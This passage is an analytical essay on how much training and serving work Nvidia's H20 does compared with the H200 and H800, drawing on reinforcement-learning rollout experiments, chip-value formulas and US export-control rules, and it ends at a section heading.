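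The speed promised to users can affect cost as much as the chip does. In SemiAnalysis' figures for R1 on an H200 at $1.22 an hour, a million tokens (input and output combined) cost $0.24 when each user receives 30 tokens per second and $1.36 when each receives 100. For V4-Pro, the cost per million tokens ranges from $0.061 in the agent sessions to $1.09 with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens.

The H20 draws less power than the H200 but uses more energy per token in these tests. Database Mart's *H20 vs H100*, a hosting company's comparison page, gives the H20's maximum power as about 400 W, compared with the H200's 700 W. Dividing those ratings by 714 and 2,200 tokens per second gives 0.16 kWh per million output tokens for the H20 and 0.09 for the H200.

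Including the rest of the data centre widens the gap in energy use. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.37 kW per H200 includes 670 W for the chip's share of the host computer, networking and cooling. If an H20 needed the same 670 W, decode would take about 0.42 kWh per million tokens, compared with 0.17 kWh on the H200.

Energy use per token depends heavily on load. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a vendor's test of DeepSeek-V3.1 on eight H20s, recorded 5.16 kWh per million tokens with one request at a time and 3.30 with two, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens. With 64 requests and answers of 512 tokens, the figure fell to 0.73. The lowest figure for any combination of lengths and load was 0.16.

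## Reinforcement learning: generating rollouts and updating the model

In reinforcement learning, the model generates rollouts through prefill and decode, as in serving, and is then updated through forward and backward passes like those of pretraining. The H20 is much closer to faster chips in decode speed than in training arithmetic, so several research groups have used H20s to generate rollouts and H800s to update the weights.

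In experiments, one H20 had 0.4 to 0.95 times the throughput of an H800 when rollouts consisted mostly of decode. The ratio was as low as 0.18 for generating the rollouts of an agent that takes many turns, and 0.11 for updating weights.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. *Generate rollouts.* The model receives a batch of prompts, such as maths problems or software bugs, and writes one or more attempts at each. An agent's rollout alternates between the model's actions and replies from its environment, such as test results or web pages.
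2. *Score the rollouts.* A program checks the result, or another model judges it.
3. *Update the weights.* The chips run the scored rollouts through the model forwards and backwards, then adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. *Send the new weights back.* The chips that generate rollouts load the updated model and start the next round.

*HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes four models used in PPO, a common method: the model in training, a frozen copy that keeps it from changing too much, a reward model that scores answers, and a critic that estimates the value of each action. The critic also has to be trained, so GRPO, a newer method that needs no critic, takes less arithmetic in its update step.

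Generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic on these tokens. Generation usually takes longer than the update, though, because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. In *OrchestrRL*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with 40 H800s generating rollouts and 32 updating weights. Generation took 1.49 times as long as the updates.

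Most answers in that test were shorter than 7,500 tokens, but a few were much longer and delayed the end of each round. When only the long answers remain, each chip has a small batch, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. The H200 should be only about 1.2 times as fast as the H20 in this phase.

### Using different chips for different steps

If rollout generation and model updates run strictly in order on separate groups of chips, each group sits idle while the other works. Developers can avoid this by using the same chips for both jobs in turn, but then they can't choose a different chip for each job.

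In asynchronous training, one group of GPUs updates the model with the last batch of rollouts while the other generates the next batch with slightly older weights. The groups need to exchange only finished rollouts, which are small, and new weights.

The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model can therefore be in different data centres. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that sending the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model over an 80-gigabit link added less than 10 seconds per round, under 2% of the total time. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that sending 61 GB of weights between clusters over ordinary Ethernet took about 30 seconds. At that rate, the weights of a trillion-parameter model in FP8 would take about eight minutes, but the chips can keep generating rollouts with the old weights during most of the transfer.

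Rollouts from a much older version of the model can make training unstable, so developers limit how out of date they may be. Gao and colleagues discard any rollout that began more than one version ago. Relaxing this limit made rounds at most 1.22 times as fast, and even a limit of two versions slowed the model's progress late in training. They used the one-version limit to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs.

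In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, Zhong and colleagues found that rewards rose almost identically with and without a one-step delay. But another team, He and colleagues, warns that out-of-date rollouts reduce accuracy and notes that asynchronous training needs memory for two copies of the model.

Asynchronous training also adds prefill, which the H20 does slowly. When new weights arrive in the middle of a rollout, the rollout's KV cache no longer matches the model. In Gao and colleagues' system, the chips reprocess the whole unfinished rollout to rebuild the cache.

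### Three experiments with H20s and H800s

Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on code and maths prompts. They first ran the whole loop on H800s in one data centre, then moved generation to 32 H20s in another. The longest answers were about 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens, depending on the test. Moving generation to the H20s raised throughput per unit of hardware cost by 23% to 31%, assuming an H800 costs 2.85 times as much as an H20.

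Yan and colleagues compared three clusters with nearly equal budgets: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 H800s and 24 H20s. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on maths problems with GRPO. At rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient at generating rollouts, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient at training. The mixed cluster, which used H20s to generate rollouts and H800s to train, finished a round at least 1.49 times as fast as either of the others.

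Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same, on rollouts alone. They used Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, on two tasks. In GEM-Math, the model solves maths problems in fewer than five turns and writes long chains of reasoning, so decode takes most of the time. The H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s, depending on batch size. In FrozenLake, a game that lasts 20 to 100 turns, the model must process new text at every turn. The H800s were faster on this task, taking as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s.

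### Converting cost ratios to chip ratios

These cost comparisons depend on rental prices, which differ between markets. Dividing out the prices shows how much work one H20 does relative to one H800. For Yan and colleagues' results, the calculation is:

- rollouts: 1.85 / 5.28 × 2.72 = 0.95
- weight updates: 1.85 / 5.28 / 3.12 = 0.11

For Gao and colleagues' results, the number of chips takes the place of the price:

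- decode-heavy rollouts: 2/6 ÷ 0.79 = 0.42, up to 2/6 ÷ 0.49 = 0.68
- prefill-heavy rollouts: 2/6 × 0.53 = 0.18

StreamRL's result also depends on how many of the original H800s were generating rollouts. If generation used a share *g* of them, and H20s do that work *e* times as cost-efficiently, then:

gain in throughput per cost = 1 / (1 − g + g/e)

If *g* was between 50% and 70%, the reported gains imply that *e* was between 1.4 and 1.9. Dividing *e* by the price ratio of 2.85 makes one H20 worth 0.48 to 0.67 H800s, similar to the GEM-Math result.

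The last column of the table gives estimates of the same ratios for the H200. The estimate for decode-heavy rollouts assumes that the H200's speed rises in proportion to its memory bandwidth.

| Work | Source | One H20, in H800s | One H20, in H200s (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, maths | Yan and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.40–0.67 |
| Rollouts, code and maths | Zhong and colleagues | 0.48–0.67 | 0.33–0.46 |
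| Rollouts, decode-heavy | Gao and colleagues | 0.42–0.68 | 0.29–0.47 |
| Rollouts, prefill-heavy | Gao and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.12–0.18 |
| Weight updates | Yan and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.09–0.11 |

Based on the figure for weight updates, it would take about nine H20s to replace one H800, more than the five to seven estimated for pretraining. Yan and colleagues report that training scaled poorly across many H20s. Their machines were also connected at only 5 GB/s, which would slow a larger cluster more.

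Their results for the whole loop suggest that these ratios are still too favorable to the H20. Each generated token also has to go through training, so the loop's cost per token is roughly the sum of the rollout and training costs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this sum is nearly the same on both chips because the H20 saves about as much on rollouts as it loses on training. An all-H20 cluster should therefore have matched an all-H800 cluster of equal cost. In the full tests, however, the H800 cluster was about 1.5 times as fast with that model and 2.1 times as fast with the 7-billion-parameter one. Over the whole loop, one H20 did the work of only 0.17 to 0.23 H800s.

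### Why the rollout results differ

All three experiments found that an H20 generates rollouts at less than 1.19 times the speed of an H800, the ratio expected if memory bandwidth alone set the speed. The H20 becomes compute-bound at much smaller batches than the H800, so the large batches common in reinforcement learning favour the H800. This probably explains much of the range in Gao and colleagues' results, which cover several batch sizes.

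Yan and colleagues' H800s may also have been slower than the others. They list the chip at 756 TFLOP/s and 2 TB/s, close to the figures for the PCIe card, while the other two teams list the SXM module's full rates. Slower memory in the H800s would make the H20 look better at decode and give the H200 2.4 times their bandwidth instead of 1.4 times. This is why the table's first row gives such a wide range for the H200.

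The H200 would improve on the H800 most at generating rollouts, because long rollouts need large KV caches. The weights of Qwen3-32B take 61 GB, which would leave 19 GB free on an H800, 35 GB on an H20 and 80 GB on an H200. The H200 would have room for more than twice as many conversations as the H20, so it could do better on such a model than you would expect from its bandwidth. Its advantage over the H800 would be smaller for weight updates and would come mainly from faster links between chips.

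The H20's cost advantage at rollouts could also disappear. At the rental prices given earlier, $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $1.22 to $2.05 for an H200, an H20 has to do 39% to 66% as much work per hour as an H200 to be equally cost-efficient. Most estimates of its relative throughput on decode-heavy rollouts fall within or below that range.

The models in these comparisons had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, except in some of Gao and colleagues' later tests, which went up to 32 billion. Results for frontier models could differ in either direction. Large mixture-of-experts models need bigger batches to become compute-bound, which helps the H20. But all three experiments used Qwen models, whose grouped-query attention suits the H20. The H20 would probably do worse with DeepSeek's latent attention, since an H800 generated about 3.3 times as many tokens per second as an H20 in the serving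 tests described earlier.

### Agents with many turns

For an agent, prefill continues throughout the rollout because each output from the environment adds new text to process. Even with the earlier text in the KV cache, this prefill work adds up over dozens of turns.

*PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured prefill and decode on H800s while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model, fixed software bugs. During one stretch of generation, decode accounted for only 3% of the tokens but 74% of the time, and prefill accounted for the rest.

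Those shares give a rough estimate of how an H20 would do the same work. If prefill took 6.7 times as long as on the H800, and decode sped up in line with memory bandwidth, the total time would be:

0.26 × 6.7 + 0.74 × 3.35 / 4.0 ≈ 2.4

One H20 would then be worth about 0.42 H800s, and prefill would take about three-quarters of its time. The H20 might do better, because in serving tests its prefill was only about three times as slow as the H100's. At that ratio, it would be worth about 0.7 H800s. By the same calculations, it would be worth 0.33 to 0.55 H200s, because the H200 would decode faster than the H800. These figures assume that only bandwidth limits decode on the H20, which is optimistic for large batches.

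A larger test by Gao and colleagues supports a low estimate of the H20's performance relative to the H800 in agent work. They trained models on a mixture of agent tasks, using either 72 H800s or 208 H20s to generate rollouts and 32 H800s in both cases to update the weights. The H20s were slower even though there were 2.9 times as many of them, so each was equivalent to less than 0.35 of an H800.

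Using more H20s can't fully make up for their lower speed. Zhu and colleagues found that increasing the number of H800s generating rollouts from 16 to 24 shortened generation by only 10%, because each chip had a smaller batch, which makes decoding less efficient. They estimate that even with unlimited chips, generation would have taken 216 seconds a round, compared with 164 seconds for the weight update.

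As in serving, a developer can instead run prefill and decode on separate chips. When Zhu and colleagues did this on 16 H800s, the best split put 8 chips on prefill for a batch of 48 rollouts and 10 for a batch of 64. Prefill's share of the chips is larger than its 26% share of the time, probably because running decode on fewer chips makes its batches larger and more efficient.

Lou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Prorsa*, tested the same idea on models with up to a trillion parameters. For the largest model, the best fixed division gave prefill five of eight groups of chips on a coding task and three of eight on general office and tool-use tasks. With frontier-sized models, then, prefill can need more than half of the chips that generate rollouts. The researchers don't name their GPUs, so these shares can't be converted to a ratio between the H20 and the H200.

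Running prefill and decode on separate chips speeds up some rollouts and slows others. Lou and colleagues adjusted the split as demand shifted, and generated agent rollouts 1.11 to 4.05 times as fast as when each chip did both stages. The gain was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, because with the stages combined, a single prompt in prefill could hold up decode on many other chips. On single-turn maths problems, where nearly all the prefill comes at the start, splitting the stages was slower in most tests. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, splitting was 9.7% faster than combining the stages at a batch size of 32, but 6.1% slower at 96.

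This arrangement could make better use of H20s by giving them only decode work. Gao and colleagues tried it on coding tasks, with H800s for prefill and H20s for decode. Compared with running both stages on every chip, rollouts were 1.03 to 1.05 times as fast for Qwen3-32B and 1.11 to 1.21 times as fast for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The split with three H800 servers and one H20 server was the slowest they tried, because the single H20 server couldn't keep up with decode.

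Running an agent's environment also takes time, which a faster GPU would not reduce. When Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on coding tasks with 32 H800s, an average round took 366 seconds. Generation took 54% of that time, weight updates 23%, and starting the environments 15%. Replacing the H800s with H200s would shorten only generation and weight updates.

### How much of training is reinforcement learning

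Developers of frontier models rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. That spending has probably grown since. SemiAnalysis later reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement had come from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. These gains show how much the later stages can add, but they don't indicate how much compute those stages used.

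The clearest reported case of reinforcement learning taking a larger share of training compute is Composer 1.5, a model from the AI coding tools company Cursor. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute for the model's reinforcement learning than for pretraining the underlying model. The article presents this as typical of frontier laboratories, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that. The research organisation Epoch AI calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. For a frontier model, reinforcement learning's share could plausibly be anywhere from a small minority to more than half.

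The evidence is better on how chip time is divided within reinforcement learning. The table counts only generation and weight updates, except that for Zhu and colleagues' test it also includes the time that generating chips spend waiting for an agent's environment.

| Training run | Chips | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, maths (Tan and colleagues) | 72 H800s | 65% |
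| 8-billion-parameter model, coding agent (Gao and colleagues) | 32 H800s | 70% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, coding agent (Zhu and colleagues) | 40 H800s | 95% |

In Gao and colleagues' production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, five-sixths of the GPUs assigned to generation or training were generating rollouts. The training GPUs still spent up to 62% of a round waiting for rollouts. Generation therefore probably takes between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the GPU time in most reinforcement learning, with a larger share for agents than for single-turn problems.

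Estimates in FLOPs understate reinforcement learning's share of chip time. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining when it estimates training compute. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. If reinforcement learning accounted for a quarter of a model's training FLOPs, it would take 40% of the chip time. If four-fifths of that went to generating rollouts, they would take 32% of the total chip time, weight updates 8% and pretraining 60%.

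## Measuring the training value of one exported chip

On the tasks described so far, an H20 does between a tenth and two-thirds as much work as an H200. Adding up exported chips requires reducing that range to one number, and the common measures produce very different results.

### Common measures

US export rules use *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. In 8-bit formats, the H20's TPP is 296 × 8, or about 2,400, and the H200's is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. BF16 gives the same results because Hopper chips run half as fast in 16-bit formats.

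A chip's value in *H100-equivalents* (H100e) is its peak FP8 or 8-bit integer rate divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI in using this unit. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. An H200 counts as 1, the same as an H100, because the unit doesn't include memory.

TPP and H100e give the same comparison of the H20 and the H200, which support the same formats, but different ones for Blackwell chips. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, does 15,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 and 5,000 in FP8. Its TPP is therefore 60,000 in FP4, equivalent to 3.8 H200s, and 40,000 in FP8, equivalent to 2.5. IFP criticises TPP for treating operations in different formats as directly comparable, when most training doesn't yet use FP4 arithmetic.

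The H20 has 0.83 times the memory bandwidth of an H200. Buyers also care about performance per dollar and per watt, and both depend on whether the buyer needs arithmetic or bandwidth.

| Measure | H20 | H200 | H20 as a share of H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 0.15 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| FP8 TFLOP/s per dollar of hourly rent | 370 | 965–1,622 | 0.23–0.38 |
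| TB/s per dollar of hourly rent | 5.0 | 2.3–3.9 | 1.3–2.1 |
| FP8 TFLOP/s per kW | 277 | 1,445 | 0.19 |
| TB/s per kW | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.07 |

The table uses the rental prices given earlier, $0.80 an hour for the H20 and $1.22 to $2.05 for the H200. The power figures add 670 W per chip for other equipment, as in the earlier energy estimates.

IFP compares chips by FLOP/s per dollar for training and by bandwidth per dollar for inference. It puts an H20's price at $11,500. At that price, the H20 provides more FLOP/s per dollar than an H200 only if the H200 costs more than about $77,000, but it provides more bandwidth per dollar if the H200 costs more than about $13,800.

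Epoch AI has started to measure inference separately. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The same processor scores about 1.9 times as high in a group of 72 linked chips as in a group of eight, so a chip's value for inference depends partly on the system it is installed in.

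### One stock of H20s, two sizes

IFP estimates that customers had installed about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. It takes SemiAnalysis's figure of 1 million for 2024 and adds 460,000 for 2025, which it gets by dividing $5.25 billion of sales by the $11,500 price. ChinaTalk gives a figure of 1,495,352, based on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI works from the H20's share of Nvidia's compute sales, which it estimates at about 13% between February 2024 and April 2025.

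Measured by FP8 arithmetic or TPP, 1.46 million H20s equal about 218,000 H200s. They equal 990,000 by memory capacity and 1.2 million by bandwidth. The count of H20s is fairly certain, so nearly all of this 5.6-fold spread comes from the choice of measure.

The number of H20s that an H200 export is equivalent to also depends on the measure used. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance reportedly received in August 2026 equal about 67,000 H20s in arithmetic throughput but 12,000 in memory bandwidth.

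ChinaTalk acknowledges that the H20 shows the weakness of H100-equivalents as a measure, and says the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models. That is true for small batches and for some models with grouped-query attention, but not in the DeepSeek serving tests described earlier.

### A formula for mixed work

Training a model involves several tasks, and the H20 has a different replacement ratio for each. Suppose a fleet of H200s spends a share *s* of its time on each task, and *r* H20s can replace one H200 at that task. Then:

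H20s needed to replace one H200 = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + …

The value of one H20 in such a fleet is 1 divided by this sum. Averaging the H20's value across tasks would overstate it. If half the work has a ratio of 6.7 and half has a ratio of 1.2, the H20 is worth 0.15 of an H200 on the first half and 0.83 on the second, for an average of 0.49. The correct value is 0.25, because an all-H20 fleet has to put most of its chips on the work they do slowly.

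The formula assumes that the owner can divide chips freely between tasks and that the tasks run at the same time, as they do in asynchronous reinforcement learning.

### A thought experiment with 1,000 H200s

Imagine a developer with 1,000 H200s doing reinforcement learning. Half of them update the model, a compute-bound task for which one H200 equals 6.7 H20s. The other half generate rollouts that consist almost entirely of decode, for which one H200 equals 1.2 H20s. A second developer who has only H20s wants to match this output:

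0.5 × 6.7 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 3.95

The second developer needs about 3,950 H20s, so each is worth 0.25 of an H200. About 3,350 of them would update the model and only 600 would generate rollouts.

If the first developer buys 1,200 H20s and uses them only for rollouts, those chips generate as many rollouts as 1,000 H200s would. All 1,000 of the developer's H200s can then update the model, up from 500. Rollouts and updates both double, so the 1,200 H20s add as much as another 1,000 H200s would. Each H20 is therefore worth 0.83 of an H200, more than three times its value in the all-H20 fleet.

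This is an example of comparative advantage. The H20 is slower than the H200 at both training and running models, but an owner of both chips gains by giving the H20s the task at which they are less far behind.

An added H20 has the higher value only while there are still H200s to move from rollouts to updates. Once all 1,000 H200s are updating the model, any further H20s have to be split between rollouts and updates, as in the all-H20 fleet, and each adds only 0.25.

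| H20s added to 1,000 H200s | Total output, in H200s | Average value of each H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,500 | 0.83 |
| 1,200 | 2,000 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 | 2,456 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 4,228 | 0.32 |

The number of H20s the developer can add before their value drops depends on how much of the work is decode. If rollouts took four-fifths of the H200s' time instead of half, the developer could add 4,800 H20s before the drop. Pure pretraining has no decode to move to the H20s, so each one is worth 0.15 of an H200 from the start.

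An H20's training value therefore depends on which chips its owner already has. The same shipment adds more training capacity at a company with many H200-class chips than at one with none.

### Rollouts with a lot of prefill

Agent rollouts weaken the case for the H20 because they include much more prefill. If the 1,000 H200s spend a quarter of their time on updates, a quarter on prefill and half on decode, an all-H20 fleet still needs 3,950 chips. Updates and prefill make up half of that time, and matching one H200 on either takes 6.7 H20s.

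The value of H20s added to the H200s now depends on how the developer runs the rollouts. If the H20s do both stages, each H200 on rollouts equals about 3.0 H20s:

(0.25 × 6.7 + 0.5 × 1.2) / 0.75 ≈ 3.0

Each H20 is then worth only 0.33. If the H200s do the prefill and the H20s do only the decode, each H20 is again worth 0.83. The tests of split rollouts described earlier showed gains from this arrangement, but smaller ones than the calculation suggests. If a task is almost all prefill, splitting it doesn't help, and the H20 is worth no more than in pretraining.

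### A limited supply of faster chips

A developer who could buy any number of H200s would have little reason to consider H20s, except on price. Chinese developers don't have that access, so the number of fast chips they already hold limits how many H20s can have the higher value.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s and that smugglers brought in chips totaling about 452,000 H100e, roughly 568,000 H100e in all. If all these chips performed like H200s and did the half-and-half work in the thought experiment, they would be enough to keep about 680,000 H20s fully used, less than half of the estimated stock. The remaining 810,000 or so would each be worth 0.25, and the average for the whole stock would be about 0.52.

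This is only a rough guide. ChinaTalk's 90% range for smuggled chips is 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, and the top of that range would be enough for every H20. Chinese companies can also rent fast chips abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at around 1 million H100e. Some of those could work with H20s in China, because asynchronous training can span data centres. But no single company controls the whole stock, so a company with H20s and nothing faster gets the lower value however many H800s its competitors own.

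### Limits on power and space

If a data centre has no spare electricity, its owner can add H20s only by switching something else off. One megawatt can run about 730 H200s or 935 H20s, counting the power used by the rest of the equipment. At peak rates, the 935 H20s would do the pretraining work of 140 H200s, 81% less than the 730 H200s would do. For decode, they would do the work of 779 H200s, or 7% more.

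The 3,950 H20s in the thought experiment need about 4.2 MW to match H200s that use 1.4 MW. The 1,200 H20s that take over rollouts need 1.3 MW, slightly less than the 1,000 H200s they replace. This saving disappears if the H20 decodes more slowly than its theoretical speed, as it did in the rollout experiments.

A shortage of space or servers is worse for the H20, because swapping one in for an H200 loses capacity at every task.

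### Serving and experiments

H20s can also add to training capacity without being used for training. A company that serves users with H200s can move that work to H20s and train on the H200s instead. If 500 of its 1,000 H200s serve users and the work is bandwidth-bound, 600 H20s would free all 500 for training. Each H20 would therefore add as much training capacity as 0.83 of an H200.

The ratio is less favourable for DeepSeek's models, at about three H20s per H200, so the company would need 1,500 H20s to free the same 500 H200s. Serving users also leaves less room for growth than reinforcement learning, where extra rollouts can feed extra updates. Once H20s serve every user, adding more doesn't free any more H200s.

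Serving probably takes most of China's AI compute. Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article that works from the demand for Chinese models, estimates a dedicated training cluster of about 128,000 H100e out of a minimum installed base of about 558,000. Serving would take the other 430,000, or 77%. The number of additional fast chips that H20s could free depends on how much of that serving H20s already do, which the estimate doesn't show.

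Developers also run many experiments before a final training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore divides their compute into research, training and inference, although it measures all three in H100e. The H20 should do somewhat better in experiments than in a frontier-sized run, because a developer can run hundreds of small experiments side by side and avoid the failures and lost efficiency of a very large cluster. The earlier estimate for clusters with equal numbers of chips was that one H200-speed chip equals about 4.9 H20s, which makes an H20 worth about 0.20 of that chip.

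However, a test that takes a day on eight H200s would take about five days on eight H20s, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. Some experiments, such as evaluating a model or writing synthetic training data, consist mainly of generating text, and the H20 would be worth as much for these as for similar rollouts.

### The calculation with measured ratios

The ratios of 6.7 and 1.2 assume that both chips run at their rated speeds. The rollout experiments imply that one H200 equals 1.5 to 3.4 H20s for decode-heavy rollouts. For updates, the plausible range is 5 to 11 H20s, with the low end taken from the pretraining estimate and the high end from Yan and colleagues.

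With these ratios, a developer using only H20s would need 3,250 to 7,200 of them to match 1,000 H200s, so each H20 would be worth 0.14 to 0.31 of an H200. A developer who already has the 1,000 H200s would need 1,500 to 3,400 H20s to double output, instead of 1,200, so each H20 would be worth 0.29 to 0.67 of an H200.

Two of the experiments used mixed clusters, which allow a more direct check, at least against the H800. In Yan and colleagues' full tests, mixed clusters were 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800 clusters of equal cost. If those clusters had the same proportions as the team's 48-chip example, 24 H800s and 24 H20s together did the work of 42 to 48 H800s. That would make each H20 worth 0.75 to 1.0 H800s, compared with 0.17 to 0.23 when H20s ran the whole loop alone.

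In their larger test on agent tasks, Gao and colleagues also generated rollouts on a mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s. Each round was 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as with 72 H800s. If the speed of a round depended only on rollouts, the 24 H20s did the work of 17 to 35 H800s, or 0.7 to 1.4 H800s each. The H20's extra bandwidth can't fully explain the upper figure. Moving the decode-heavy tasks to the H20s probably also helped the H800s with the prefill-heavy tasks they kept. When H20s generated all the rollouts, each did less than 0.35 times the work of an H800.

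Both experiments support the main result of the thought experiment, that the H20 is worth several times as much when used with faster chips. The figures would be lower if those faster chips were H200s, which decode faster than H800s. The formula also leaves out the extra time needed to send new weights between different chips. Yan and colleagues' two groups of chips exchanged data at only 1.5 GB/s, and sending new weights took 13.5% of the training time, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone.

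The formula can also cover a whole training programme. The previous section's example divides chip time into 60% pretraining, 32% rollouts and 8% updates. At peak rates, one H200 would equal 4.9 H20s:

0.68 × 6.7 + 0.32 × 1.2 ≈ 4.9

The table gives the value of one H20 as a fraction of an H200. Most figures in the last column are estimates for the H200 based on tests of the H800 or H100.

| What the H20 does | Value at peak rates | Value from measured ratios |
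|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.15 | 0.14–0.20 |
| Small training experiments | 0.15 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, without H200s | 0.20 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Reinforcement learning, half updates and half rollouts, without H200s | 0.25 | 0.14–0.31 |
| Decode-heavy rollouts, beside H200s that do the updates | 0.83 | 0.29–0.67 |
| Agents' rollouts, both prefill and decode, beside H200s | 0.15–0.33 | 0.12–0.55 |
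| Serving DeepSeek models, which frees H200s for training | 0.15–0.83 | 0.30–0.38 |

None of the measured ranges reaches the bandwidth ratio of 0.83, so memory bandwidth alone overstates the H20's value in every row. H100-equivalents are about right for pretraining but understate the H20's value for most of the other uses.

Based on the pretraining row, the whole stock of 1.46 million H20s is equivalent to 204,000 to 292,000 H200s. Based on the row for decode-heavy rollouts, it is equivalent to 420,000 to 980,000, but only if the H20s' owners also had about that many H200s to update the models.

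## What the hardware does and does not show about export policy

The value of an exported H20 depends on the work it does and on its owner's other chips. Officials can't predict either with much confidence, so export rules limit chip specifications instead. Three arguments dominate the debate over where to set those limits. The first is that the H20 is an inference chip and adds little to frontier training. The second is that inference now drives capability, so the United States should have controlled the H20. The third is that the H200 is a generation old, so selling it is a modest concession.

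### How the rules measure a chip

The H20 falls within the limits set by *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The Bureau wanted to cover less powerful chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

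The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restates the limits and defines the terms. Exporters must calculate a chip's TPP from its dense rate, using the number format that gives the highest result. They need a licence to sell a data-centre chip to China, or in some cases need only notify the Bureau in advance, if the chip fits any row of this table.

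| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H20 fits none of them. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. Its processor is large, at about 814 square millimetres, and slow for its size, so its performance density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 limit.

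The H200's TPP of 15,832 is far over the export limits, though sources differ on the amount. IFP says almost ten times, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says nine times more. Both seem to use the 1,600 limit, which the H20 also exceeds. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit, which applies at any performance density.

None of these limits includes memory bandwidth. The rules do control high-bandwidth memory sold on its own if it provides more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, but they exempt memory packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 without a licence when it couldn't buy the same kind of memory separately.

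The government closed this gap for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

US rules define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 200 petaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, or 100 in 64-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, from the same month, calculates that about 2,700 H20s would meet this definition in about 15,000 cubic feet.

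The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the H200 rule, sets limits on arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. The Bureau reviews license applications case by case for chips under both limits, and otherwise presumes it will refuse them. The table compares the limits with four chips. The B300 is a leading Blackwell chip. President Trump declined to approve the B30A, a version for China with about half the B300's performance. The figures for these two chips are calculated from IFP's server specifications.

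| | Limit | H20 | H200 | B30A | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 21,000 | 2,368 | 15,832 | about 27,000 | 54,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | about 4 | 8 |

The B30A is over the TPP limit only because it can calculate in FP4. In FP8, its TPP would be about 18,000.

The rule has other conditions:

- A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
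- The buyer must screen remote users and keep out military ones.
- Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the total processing performance of that chip sold for use in the United States.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that the last condition allows about 900,000 H200-equivalents, which it describes as about two years of Chinese chip production. The production estimates it uses range from 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year, which implies one and a half to four years.

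### The H20 as an inference chip

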